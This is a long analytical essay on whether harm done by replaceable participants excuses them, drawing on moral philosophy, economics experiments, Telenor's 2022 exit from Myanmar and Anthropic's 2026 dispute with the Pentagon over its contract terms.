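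In Williams's companion case, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. On the utilitarian view, Jim would be responsible for the twenty deaths, since he could have prevented them. Williams accepts that the deaths would in some sense be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but not that Jim would have made them happen. Pedro has intentions of his own, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Similarly, if the zealous chemist develops a worse weapon, that is his own act, and George's refusal only left the job open to him.

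A critic may say that George is just being squeamish and putting his own feelings ahead of other people's interests. Williams answers that George's revulsion expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, so it is not simply an unpleasant experience to weigh against a salary. George could treat it as mere discomfort only if he already saw his own convictions from the outside, as a utilitarian would, and Williams thinks that someone who does this loses his integrity in the most literal sense.

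Even Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. He supposed that the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, but objected to how easily utilitarianism reaches that answer. His argument gives George a serious reason to refuse, but doesn't show that this reason outweighs any amount of harm. It also doesn't suggest that refusing will reduce the harm. The drug companies had similar grounds for refusing to supply drugs for executions.

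### Complicity

Another reply is based on a person's part in what a group does, whether or not the work conflicts with that person's deepest commitments. A getaway driver who knowingly helped with a robbery and took a share of the money can't defend himself by proving that the gang had a second driver waiting. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint wrong are accountable for it regardless of how much difference their own contribution made. If Kutz is right, a participant who shows that someone else would have taken his place has shown only that he did not increase the harm, and he is still accountable for helping to cause it.

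In the unpublished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) examines a case in which two men shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot made the death any earlier, so each man could say that his changed nothing. Parfit had explained the wrong in an earlier book by appealing to what the men did together, but by 1988 he thought this unnecessary. If neither man knew about the other, each is to blame for trying to kill the victim. If they had agreed to shoot, each made a difference by agreeing, because his agreement made the other more likely to fire.

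The case is harder when nobody conspired and everyone knows that the harm will happen anyway. Parfit thinks blame then depends on motives and details. Someone who thinks complicity matters will find this too lenient towards a supplier who knowingly profits from a harmful trade. Someone who cares only about outcomes will ask who is better off if the supplier withdraws, and facts about whether another firm would step in can't settle their disagreement.

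### Small shares and small chances

Kagan (2011) points out that even people who judge acts only by their results have trouble with cases in which a large group does harm but no member seems to make a difference. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, used a story about bandits to show that a contribution too small to notice can still count.

In Glover's example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. The bandits later have moral doubts, so on their next raid, when every bowl holds a hundred beans, each bandit takes one bean from each bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one. But each has still taken a hundred beans, the equivalent of one lunch, and the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that where harm is a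 matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. If it takes a hundred such acts to do a noticeable harm, each act does a hundredth of that harm.

In other cases the harm doesn't build up gradually but happens or fails to happen at some threshold. Suppose that 100 suppliers serve a weapons programme that will do 10,000 units of harm. The programme will collapse if enough of them refuse, but nobody knows how many refusals that would take. If each supplier has a 1% chance of being the one whose refusal tips the outcome, the expected effect of refusing is

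0.01 × 10,000 = 100 units of harm prevented.

A supplier who says "it will almost certainly make no difference" is right, but has given up the chance to prevent 100 units of harm on average. Parfit explains why the average matters with an example about ten miners trapped together, who are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing one floodgate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing another does the reverse. Closing a third saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is the right choice, even though it is certain not to save all ten.

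These calculations do not refute the replacement excuse when replacement is complete. Parfit imagines people pouring water into a cart that will carry it to wounded men in a desert. While the cart has room, each extra pint gives every man one more very small drop, and those drops matter. Once the cart is full, adding another pint only makes a pint overflow. A supplier is in the same position if an equally capable rival is waiting to take every order, so its chance of changing the outcome is close to zero rather than 1%.

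Withdrawing can do more good if others might also withdraw. In the bank example, the first exit achieves nothing by itself but allows a second one to cut lending by $4 million. If there is a 25% chance that another bank will leave, the first bank's exit cuts lending by $1 million on average. Parfit argues that even a slight chance that enough others will join in is reason to try for the better outcome, if trying can do no harm. But a bank that is the only one to leave may lose income without reducing lending, and if its replacement is more harmful, its exit makes things worse. The bank then has to estimate what the others will do.

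### Why the outcomes may differ after all

People often answer the excuse that someone else will do it anyway by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover doesn't think this helps. He follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a fair version of the question must include all the relevant facts. The question then becomes what would happen if every scientist took a harmful job whenever an equally qualified scientist would otherwise take it, and nothing would change. Ignoring what others will do can be disastrous, as when one country disarms alone because it would be best if all countries did.

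Glover himself accepts that outcomes decide the matter but denies that they would be the same whether the scientist took the job or refused it. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for useful work, while the person who takes the job instead might not otherwise have done anything useful. The refusal may also make such research slightly less respectable among colleagues, an effect that a rival candidate's failure to get the job would not have. The scientist can also campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.

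These effects can reinforce themselves, in processes Glover calls spirals. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it drops and its value falls further. Similarly, if several respected researchers refuse, others may find it easier to do the same. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Usually no one can know in advance when a spiral will start or how fast it will move, so its effect is easy to exaggerate or ignore.

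Glover also sees a practical problem with the ambitious version. A scientist who takes the weapons job in order to do it badly, working just hard enough not to get fired, has to deceive his employer every day, and such dishonesty is hard to confine to one part of his life. He may also come to despise himself, even if he thinks his reasons are sound. George would face this problem, because his taking the job does good only if he achieves less than someone else would have. The problem doesn't arise where being careful means working more safely rather than more slowly. Maersk, for example, could openly tell a shipbreaking yard to put in better floors.

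Williams expected some of these replies and thought they would not change the utilitarian answer in George's case. George is not a public figure, and other people have probably already made up their minds about weapons research. Glover agrees that side effects won't always defeat the excuse. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might, on balance, do best to take the job.

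But Glover then criticizes the refusal to judge by outcomes. He quotes Solzhenitsyn, who held that a brave person lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer so that this person can keep his hands clean. We can admire the character of someone who could never work on such weapons and still think the refusal was a mistake. Glover also doubts that strong moral feelings are always a guide to what is right. For example, an atheist who had to go to church as a child may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. Williams could reply that George's opposition is a considered conviction, not a leftover habit. That is a good answer to the example, but it doesn't settle how much harm a conviction can justify.

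### Taking a controversial job to do good

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) turns the same reasoning into practical advice, beginning with good work. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week, and the person who would otherwise have had the job would save nine, the worker's contribution is one life a week. Someone who takes a well-paid job and gives away most of the salary may do much more good, since the person who would otherwise have had that job would probably have donated little.

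MacAskill then applies this to a petrochemical engineer called Sophie. If she turns the job down, someone else will take it and the company will emit about as much carbon dioxide. If she takes it, her donations will help people and nobody will be worse off. She might even reduce emissions slightly, because she cares about them. He concludes that people who want to do good should often prefer such a career to a less lucrative one that nobody objects to.

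MacAskill's conclusion is narrower than the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. He ranks careers by how much good they do rather than deciding which are permissible, and the engineer's case depends on her giving the money away. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as hit man and concentration camp guard. He also warns that people may burn out in work they hate, or pick up their colleagues' values and stop donating.

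He answers the integrity objection by saying that many people have no deep commitment against a particular industry, and that others have misunderstood their own commitment. A campaigner who opposes oil companies because she wants to limit climate change may serve that aim better by earning money at one. He points to Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated to pay for Karl Marx's research. He also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews.

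Schindler is a poor precedent for most companies, however. He deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, and he spent the proceeds on rescuing people. A firm that does the harmful work as well as it can and pays the profits to its shareholders has neither justification.

MacAskill's example of the charity also points to a weakness in the oil example. The charity's next choice saves nine lives instead of ten because employers try to hire the best candidate, and an oil company does too. If Sophie is 10% more productive than the next candidate and her work leads to more oil, refusing the job would prevent about a tenth of the harm it does. If she takes it, her donations have to do enough good to make up for that extra harm.

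Other critics have questioned whether donations could make up for the harm. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre quotes a Wall Street veteran on how much the mortgage securitisation industry would have to give to charity to undo its damage: "More than they have ever made." This is a strong point against the industry as a whole, but it doesn't show what one more trader adds, which is what MacAskill was asking.

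Advocates of the argument have also pointed out its limits. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, showed that comparing a worker with one replacement is too simple, because the replacement leaves another job, which someone else fills, and so on. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had promoted the argument, published *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). It says that people who fit a job well are probably not very replaceable, and that a much more detailed analysis is needed before anyone can be confident that a job has little impact.

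### Why selling shares is replaceable and voting is not

An investor who dislikes what a company does can sell the shares or use them to vote for a change. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales compare the two in a mathematical model. They find that other investors offset much of the effect of selling, but not the effect of voting.

When investors sell on moral grounds, the share price dips and people without those concerns buy the shares. The price doesn't fully recover, because the buyers now have more money in one company and want compensation for the extra risk. The company has a reason to change only if its value falls by more than the change would cost. An investor who cares about real effects has little reason to join the sale, since someone else will own the shares and the company will probably carry on as before.

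A vote works differently because a successful resolution binds the whole company, including shareholders who voted against it. Suppose a company could prevent $5 million of harm by spending $1 million on cleaner equipment. A shareholder who owns 0.1% of the company would bear $1,000 of the cost, while everyone else would gain about $4 million after the other shareholders paid their share. She should therefore vote for the change if she gives other people's gains and losses at least 1/4,000 of the weight she gives her own. A sole owner would have to pay the full $1 million, so he would need to care far more about other people to make the same choice.

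In the model, voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible. Selling does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither generally produces the best result.

The result assumes that shareholders hold small stakes in many companies, vote as if their vote could decide the outcome, and get to vote on the decision itself. In practice, many resolutions are only advisory, fund managers vote on behalf of millions of savers, and company executives can be slow to carry out a change they dislike. A controlling owner can also outvote everyone else. If the company responds to a successful vote by selling its dirty plant, the vote may only have moved the harm to a new owner.

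A company deciding whether to leave an industry faces a choice like the investor's. If it leaves, a rival can take its place, but an industry-wide rule that it helps bring about also binds its rivals, at least within the country that adopts it.

### What people do in experiments

Economists have tested in laboratories whether people behave worse when someone else might do the harm anyway. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech let participants either receive €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or receive nothing and let it live. About 46% took the money.

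Other participants bargained in a market. A seller with a mouse and a buyer could split €20 if they agreed on a price, in which case the mouse died. About 72% of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was about 76%. A seller who refused in the two-person market saved the mouse, but in the larger market the buyer might have gone to another seller, so sellers could use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Because the two market figures are so close, most of the increase over 46% must have some other cause.

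The market may not be the cause. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir repeated the experiment with additional treatments in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023). They found the same difference but traced it to repetition, because the traders had chosen over several rounds and the people deciding alone had chosen once. The mice were also surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, so a participant who took the money might have felt that he was declining to save a mouse rather than killing one.

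A later experiment better isolated the feeling of making no difference. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber put participants in groups of eight who decided simultaneously. If any of them chose the money, all eight mice died. A significantly larger share agreed to the killing than among people who each decided alone about one mouse. Results were similar when charity donations replaced the mice, and participants' beliefs about whether their own choice would matter explained much of the effect.

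Those beliefs could be quite reasonable. If each of the other seven members has a 46% chance of taking the money, all seven refuse only about 1.3% of the time. One person's choice to take the money then kills about a tenth of a mouse on average (8 × 0.013), compared with a whole mouse for someone deciding alone. But the group does much more damage. With the same 46% chance for each person, all eight mice die in more than 99% of groups, while eight people deciding separately would kill fewer than four on average. The experiment therefore shows how a group can cause more harm even though each member correctly believes that his own choice hardly matters, and it doesn't show that participants were deceiving themselves.

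In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, Bartling and Özdemir looked for what stops people from using this excuse. Participants acted more selfishly when somebody else could do the selfish act instead, but only where they did not share a social norm that the act was immoral. This supports Glover's view that a refusal can matter through its effect on what other people consider respectable. But a board's decision about a billion-dollar business is very different from an individual's decision about a small payment. A director may share the norm and still feel bound to protect the shareholders or the staff.

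### How to test the claim

Anyone who seriously argues that someone else will do it should be able to name the replacement, because a rival can take over only if it has the equipment, licences, staff and money, and wants the business. 80,000 Hours suggests that job applicants ask an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. A company can similarly ask a customer what it would do if the company turned down the work, although a customer who wants a lower price has a motive to exaggerate its alternatives.

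The chain of replacements that Todd describes also applies to firms. Suppose a rival takes over 100 units of harmful business but has to turn away 40 units of the same kind from other customers, who then give up. Total activity has fallen by 40 units, so the replacement rate is 60%, although looking only at the original customer would suggest 100%.

A rival may also need time to replace the firm. If a firm leaves a ten-year contract and a rival needs two years to build up capacity, the rival replaces only 80% of the activity. The exit then increases total harm only if the rival does more than 1.25 times as much harm per unit as the firm. If the rival has only an even chance of taking over at all, the expected replacement rate falls to 40%, and the rival would have to be more than 2.5 times as harmful for the exit to increase expected harm. A delay may also give a government time to pass a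 law or customers time to find an alternative.

The claim that the rival is worse needs evidence about the rival's conduct, such as accident records, emissions or inspection reports. The American factory sales suggest that a reputation for carelessness is not enough, because the buyers faced less scrutiny than the sellers but did not, on average, pollute more. The firm that stays must also show that its care will last. If it has to match the rival's prices to keep the business, it may become just as careless.

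Whoever makes this argument usually gains if others accept it. Maersk, for example, expected to save a lot of money by using the beaches. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but a company with so much at stake shouldn't be the only judge of how bad its competitors are. It could let an outsider judge them, publish in advance what it will do differently from its likely replacement, and agree to leave if it doesn't. It could also give away the extra profit, as MacAskill's engineer does with her salary. Staying on those terms would be some evidence that the company believes its own argument.

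## Telenor's sale in Myanmar and the standards for responsible exit

A company can still cause harm by how it leaves. Telenor, a telecommunications company majority-owned by the Norwegian state, sold its mobile network in Myanmar in March 2022. It said it could no longer respect human rights there and keep its employees safe. The network kept running, and a group with close ties to Myanmar's military ended up controlling it.

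### From the coup to the sale

Telenor began operating in Myanmar in 2014, during a partial transition to civilian rule, and had about 18 million customers there by 2021. The most detailed public account of its exit is the Norwegian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2025). Norway set up the contact point to promote the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a set of recommendations on responsible business, and to handle complaints that companies have not followed them.

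After the military seized full power on 1 February 2021, it demanded that Telenor hand over records of whom particular customers had called and where they had been. It also ordered the company to activate interception equipment, which lets the authorities listen to calls and read text messages in real time.

In 2021 Telenor received 153 requests for past customer data, up from 97 the year before, and met 96% of them. It met every request that came after the coup, so the six or so refusals must date from January. One request could cover several people. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK reported that the military received data on about 1,300 customers, and that nearly 500 risked arrest if Telenor complied.

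Telenor refused to activate live interception, saying that doing so would have breached Norwegian and EU sanctions and put customers in severe danger. But it had bought, installed and tested the equipment, and it later admitted that it would probably have switched the equipment on if the military had threatened its staff.

According to the Norwegian National Contact Point, Telenor considered returning its licence, shutting down the network at once, or selling the business. On 8 July 2021 it announced a sale to M1 Group, a Lebanese investment company, for $105 million. Telenor argued that the sale would keep customers, hospitals and banks connected, save its employees' jobs and preserve an operator independent of the military.

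By November 2021, the press had reported that the junta would insist on a local majority owner. M1's partner was Shwe Byain Phyu Group, whose military ties were public knowledge. Telenor ran an integrity check but went ahead without speaking to the group. The sale closed on 25 March 2022. The new owners took over the stored customer records and the interception equipment along with the network, which is now called ATOM.

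### Whether the sale made surveillance worse

Zhang (2026), in *What telecoms leave behind when they exit a country*, notes that a company selling a telecom network hands over, along with physical assets, data that can expose users' movements. The harm therefore depends on both how the buyer runs the network and what data the seller has already collected.

Compared with Telenor staying, the replacement rate was close to 1, because the network kept operating after the sale. Telenor had met every request for old records since the coup, so the new owner could hardly comply with more, though an owner friendlier to the military might volunteer data that nobody had formally requested. There was more room for harm to increase through live interception. A 2024 study of digital risks in Myanmar, which Telenor funded, advised people to assume that interception was active on the networks of all four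 mobile operators, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't prove what ATOM does. The sale probably increased the danger to customers, but nobody has measured by how much.

Shutting down the network instead would have cut off customers who relied on it for medical care or to organise, at least until they found another operator. Some might have switched to Mytel, which was linked to the military, and faced closer surveillance than before. A shutdown would also have left the old records in a data centre in an area under martial law. Protecting the people in those records required deleting the data, whatever happened to the network.

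### What Telenor could have done

In July 2021 SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, complained to the contact point on behalf of 474 civil society groups in Myanmar, which stayed anonymous for their safety. SOMO's *Telenor's exit from Myanmar* notes that a UN fact-finding mission had named M1 in 2019 over its investment in a company with commercial ties to the military. SOMO wanted Telenor to look urgently for a more responsible buyer and, if it couldn't find one, to give the proceeds to a fund for striking workers in Myanmar. It also called for a fund to help customers whom the military might target using Telenor's data.

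Telenor replied that it had no better option, and it never changed that view, even after the junta demanded a local majority owner. The junta would probably have imposed the same condition on any foreign buyer, so a more careful buyer might not have kept the network out of the military's reach. Telenor's defence is weaker against the demand to give up the money because, according to ForUM's *Telenor’s disengagement in Myanmar facing OECD Guidelines complaint*, it had already written off its investment in Myanmar in May 2021.

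Telenor's main defence is that it was protecting its 734 employees in Myanmar. It says staff who deleted customer records could have faced execution without trial, and that the military would most likely have noticed before they finished. Refusing to hand over records could have led to prison, torture or death. Telenor (2025) argues that an employer can't give instructions that put employees' lives at direct risk.

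The Norwegian National Contact Point accepted that protecting staff is a core duty, but found in December 2025 that Telenor had wrongly put employees first in every case, without weighing the danger to them against the danger to particular customers. It also found that Telenor should have:

- carried out a new human rights assessment when it learned that M1 would need a local majority owner
- written specific human rights policies and procedures into the sale contract, instead of relying on M1's spoken assurances
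- warned customers, especially those most at risk, how the authorities could misuse their records
- consulted people in Myanmar whom the sale might endanger.

Telenor objects that the contact point overlooked critical facts. The contact point would not accept evidence that it couldn't share with SOMO, and Telenor withheld its risk assessments to protect people in Myanmar. The one post-coup human rights assessment Telenor did hand over covered immediate abandonment and insolvency, neither of which happened. Outsiders therefore can't tell how carefully Telenor weighed the sale.

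On the published evidence, Telenor's defence is strongest for the months after the coup, when deleting data or refusing orders could have led to deaths. It is weaker for not taking steps that would have endangered nobody, such as teaching customers before the coup what their phone records reveal.

Telenor says that human rights standards did not formally include early exit planning until 2022 or 2023, and the contact point did not settle whether the Guidelines strictly required it. But the danger was visible. The military had attacked the Rohingya minority with extreme brutality in 2017, and Flamman's *Telenor lämnade Myanmar* reports that the International Court of Justice judged this violence to be genocide in November 2026. In January 2021, weeks before the coup, a consultancy told Telenor that the authorities' demands were growing more severe. Telenor had also decided not to activate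 live interception, so it had reason to plan for being forced out.

The complaint had little chance of changing the sale. The contact point accepted it in September 2021, but Telenor asked to postpone formal mediation on security grounds, and the talks began three months after the deal closed. The two sides agreed that every option had carried severe risks, and they agreed to explore a fund for people in danger because of their digital records. SOMO and its partners proposed $180 million, or $10 per former customer, to pay for measures such as secure communications and emergency grants. Telenor wanted to limit the scheme to raising awareness of digital risks. The mediation ended in 2024 without a full agreement.

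### Police charges and a class action in Norway

On 15 September 2026, Norwegian police searched Telenor's headquarters and announced two preliminary charges against the company (Andersrød, 2026, *Myanmar-saken*). A preliminary charge makes the company a formal suspect but is not an indictment. The police have charged no individuals.

The criminal investigation service suspects Telenor of complicity in crimes against humanity because its subsidiary repeatedly gave customer records to the regime between the coup and the sale. The security service suspects it of breaking sanctions law. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Myanmar-saken*, the sale included sanctioned surveillance equipment, and the foreign ministry had not authorised it. Of the two suspicions, only the less serious one, breaking sanctions, concerns the exit itself.

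In response to the staff-safety defence, the prosecutor accepts that Telenor was in a very difficult position but says the threshold for pleading necessity is high in such a serious case (Dagens PS, *Telenor-skandalen*). A legal expert quoted in Seglsten's *Tror etterforskningen av Telenor Myanmar kan ta flere år* (2026) expects the investigation to take years.

Former customers are also seeking compensation. A Swedish non-profit organisation filed a class action in April 2026 on behalf of at least 1,253 people, seeking about €9,000 for each. Digi.no's *Myanmar-saken* reports that a district court let the case proceed in September and that the total claim is at least 130 million kroner. Customers belong to the class unless they opt out. Telenor appealed in October, according to Cedar News' *Telenor anker i Myanmar-saken. Hyklersk, mener saksøkerne* (2026).

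The complainants include the widow of Phyo Zeya Thaw, a rapper and member of parliament whom the junta executed in 2022. She says that soldiers or police arrested him right after the junta obtained his account information, according to Global Voices' *Norway’s Telenor telecom faces lawsuit for giving user data to Myanmar junta* (2026). Telenor disputes liability. The contact point thought it probable that Telenor's records could have been "part of a puzzle" for the authorities, but it did not investigate individual cases. Proving a link between the records and the arrests will be harder if the military had other ways to find the same people.

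The Norwegian state's role is also under scrutiny. Parliament opened an inquiry in December 2025. In October 2026 a customer complained to the body that monitors Norway's compliance with European single-market law. Digi.no's *Telenor-kunde fra Myanmar klager Norge inn for Esa* (2026) reports his claim that the Norwegian authorities failed to protect his personal data when Telenor sold the business.

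### What the standards require

Responsible disengagement means leaving a business or relationship while identifying, preventing and repairing the harm the departure causes. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company linked to abuse through a business partner should use its influence to stop the abuse and try to gain more influence if it has too little. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that doing so might cause. If it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the abuse, and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

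The OECD Guidelines also treat disengagement as a last resort. Their 2023 update added that a departing company should consult the people affected in good time and, where possible, take reasonable steps to prevent or reduce the harm its departure causes. A company that caused or contributed to harm should help repair it, even after it leaves. Also in 2023, the UN human rights office advised companies in dangerous places to plan their exit when they start operations, for example by arranging compensation for employees in advance.

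These passages mainly concern ending a relationship with a supplier or other partner, while Telenor sold its own subsidiary. But Telenor and SOMO agreed in the mediation that the duty to assess human rights risks also applied to the sale.

Neither the UN principles nor the OECD Guidelines are legally binding on companies. A contact point can publish findings and recommendations, but it can't order compensation or force a company into mediation. Eye on ESG, a legal commentary site, argues that the process can still prompt lawsuits. Lawyers gave notice of the claim against Telenor two months before the contact point published its findings.

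The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive is binding law, but the EU weakened it in early 2026, before any company had to comply. The original 2024 text required a company, as a last resort, to end its relationship with a business partner if the company could not prevent severe harm. The revised directive replaces this duty with a duty to suspend the relationship. The company doesn't have to suspend if doing so would cause manifestly worse harm, but it must be able to justify that decision to the regulator. If it does suspend, it has to give reasonable notice and address the harm the suspension causes.

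The revised directive covers only very large companies, generally those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and they have until July 2029 to comply. It has no specific rules on selling a subsidiary. The binding rules that matter for Telenor are older ones on sanctions, complicity in crimes and compensation.

### Ways to limit the harm of leaving

A departing company can try to lower either the replacement rate or the harm intensity.

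| Tool | What it mainly changes | Cost to the departing company | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing instead of selling | Replacement rate | The sale price | Customers may move to a worse rival or lose a vital service |
| Screening buyers | Harm intensity | Time, and perhaps a lower price | The buyer can resell or take on a partner |
| Conditions in the sale contract | Harm intensity | A lower price | Somebody has to check and enforce them |
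| Keeping liability or funding cleanup | Harm intensity, and repair afterwards | An open-ended bill, or money set aside | Payment may come too late for the victims |
| Deleting data or disabling equipment | Harm intensity | A less valuable business, and possible danger to staff | It may be impossible once a crisis begins |
| Phased handover with monitoring | Harm intensity | Longer exposure to the same risks | Influence fades as the seller's stake shrinks |
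| Leaving jointly with rivals | Replacement rate | Negotiation, and possible trouble with competition law | One large rival that stays can take the business |

Closing an operation has the most direct effect when the activity itself causes the harm and few others can expand to replace it. In the European study of factories that changed owners, emissions fell sharply only where the acquired firm shut down. Closing works less well when others can fill the gap, as loggers did outside the protected forests of the Pacific Northwest, unless somebody also buys and closes the sites they would use. A phone network is a poor candidate for closure because people depend on it.

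Screening can delay a bad sale, but there is little evidence that it prevents one. In Nigeria, the regulator's doubts about the buyers only delayed the sale of Shell's onshore business. Telenor's screening of M1 became much less useful once the junta required another majority owner. A seller can guard against this by reserving the right to cancel the sale if control of the buyer changes, but this helps only if the seller has another option.

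How well conditions in a sale contract work depends on whether the seller means to enforce them. Lundbeck's restrictions on pentobarbital stayed in place when it sold the drug to Akorn, and prisons had to look for other sources. The contract for the tanker *Maran Centaurus* also required a safe breaking yard, but the ship went to a beach in Bangladesh. A seller could hold back part of the price until an independent auditor confirms that the buyer has kept its promises. This would give a commercial buyer a reason to comply, but probably not a buyer that must obey a military government.

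Continuing liability gives the seller a reason to choose a careful buyer, as with ships and oil wells, and a cleanup bond pays even if both companies fail. Money paid years later can plug a well but can't undo an execution, though it can still help people hide, secure their phones or support their families. Nobody has set up such a fund for Myanmar, and in December 2025 Telenor was still promising only to explore one. The proposed $180 million is $75 million more than the sale price, while the class action seeks at least about €11 million, about an eighth of the sale price.

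Deleting data is unusually effective because no rival can replace what the seller destroys. A company that routinely deletes call records after three months gives its buyer an eighth as much data on customers' movements as one that keeps them for 24 months. The Norwegian National Contact Point suggests that, before the coup, Telenor could have looked for ways to store less data. Routine deletion would not have required anyone to wipe a server under martial law, although Myanmar's rules might have limited how much Telenor could delete. As far as the public record shows, nobody tried it, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would have worked.

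In Thailand, Telenor merged its business with a local company in 2023 and later sold most of its stake. Selling in stages is therefore commercially possible, but it is unknown whether this protects customers. Even with Maersk's monitoring at Alang, it was unclear how much the company had improved the yard. In Myanmar, a long handover would also have given the military more time to pressure Telenor's managers.

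The banks' retreat from coal is the best evidence that joint exit can work, because other lenders only partly replaced the lost funding. Joint exit by mobile operators would be dangerous, however, because it could leave people with only operators that the military controls or influences. The contact point suggests that Telenor could instead have worked with other companies before the coup to gain influence over the military, which would have made it safer for each of them to refuse the military's demands. It is doubtful that the junta would have given way.

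### Whether exit duties keep companies from leaving

If leaving responsibly is expensive, a company may prefer to stay. Suppose it loses $5 million a year in a country, and a responsible exit costs $40 million more than a quick sale. If the duty to act responsibly applies only when it leaves, staying is cheaper for up to eight years. The company could present its reluctance to pay as concern for its customers by claiming that any buyer would treat them worse.

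The UN principles are meant to prevent this by placing duties on companies that stay as well as those that leave. SOMO likewise argues that fossil fuel companies can't use the need for a responsible exit as a reason to keep extracting. The charges in Norway suggest that staying offers little legal protection, because the accusation of complicity in crimes against humanity covers the months when Telenor still owned the network.

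The standards generally ask a company to take steps that are reasonable in the circumstances. Duties to consult and give notice can be impossible to meet in an emergency, and requiring a company to meet all of them before leaving would keep it from leaving. The contact point accepted that Telenor could not be fully open after the coup, but expected it to look for safer ways to help customers, such as confidential talks.

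A company can also set the money aside earlier. If the company in the example had paid $40 million into a customer fund when it entered the country, and could not recover it by staying, it would have no financial reason to delay its exit. An oil company's sinking fund for plugging wells works in a similar way.

But this makes it harder to enter a risky country, and the companies most likely to stay away are those that take the duty seriously. If Telenor had stayed out of Myanmar, a less careful operator might have won the licence and might not have resisted live interception for even a year.

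## Military AI after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon removed the AI company Anthropic as a supplier in 2026 because it refused a new contract term. Anthropic would have stayed under the old terms, whereas Telenor chose to leave Myanmar. The Pentagon then turned to rivals that had accepted the new term, so the case can be tested for leakage in the same way as a voluntary exit.

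### Google and Project Maven

In an earlier dispute, the company did choose to leave. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify vehicles, buildings and other objects in drone footage, and Google helped build the software. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter of protest. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

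After Google left, Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software, took over much of the work along with other contractors. It now operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

Google later returned to military work. In 2022 it became one of four suppliers on a large Pentagon cloud computing contract, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. That July it won a Pentagon AI agreement worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

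### From contract to blacklist

Military and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) give the fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's policy let military users use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human deciding to.

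In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, and in February xAI accepted that condition for its model, Grok.

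Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work as a danger to national security, or use the Defense Production Act to force it, as a company essential to national security, to supply Claude without restrictions.

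Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain label and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic said no amount of intimidation or punishment would change its position.

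Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote that they were "very close", but no deal followed. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so on 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its own product. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.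 Lin also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

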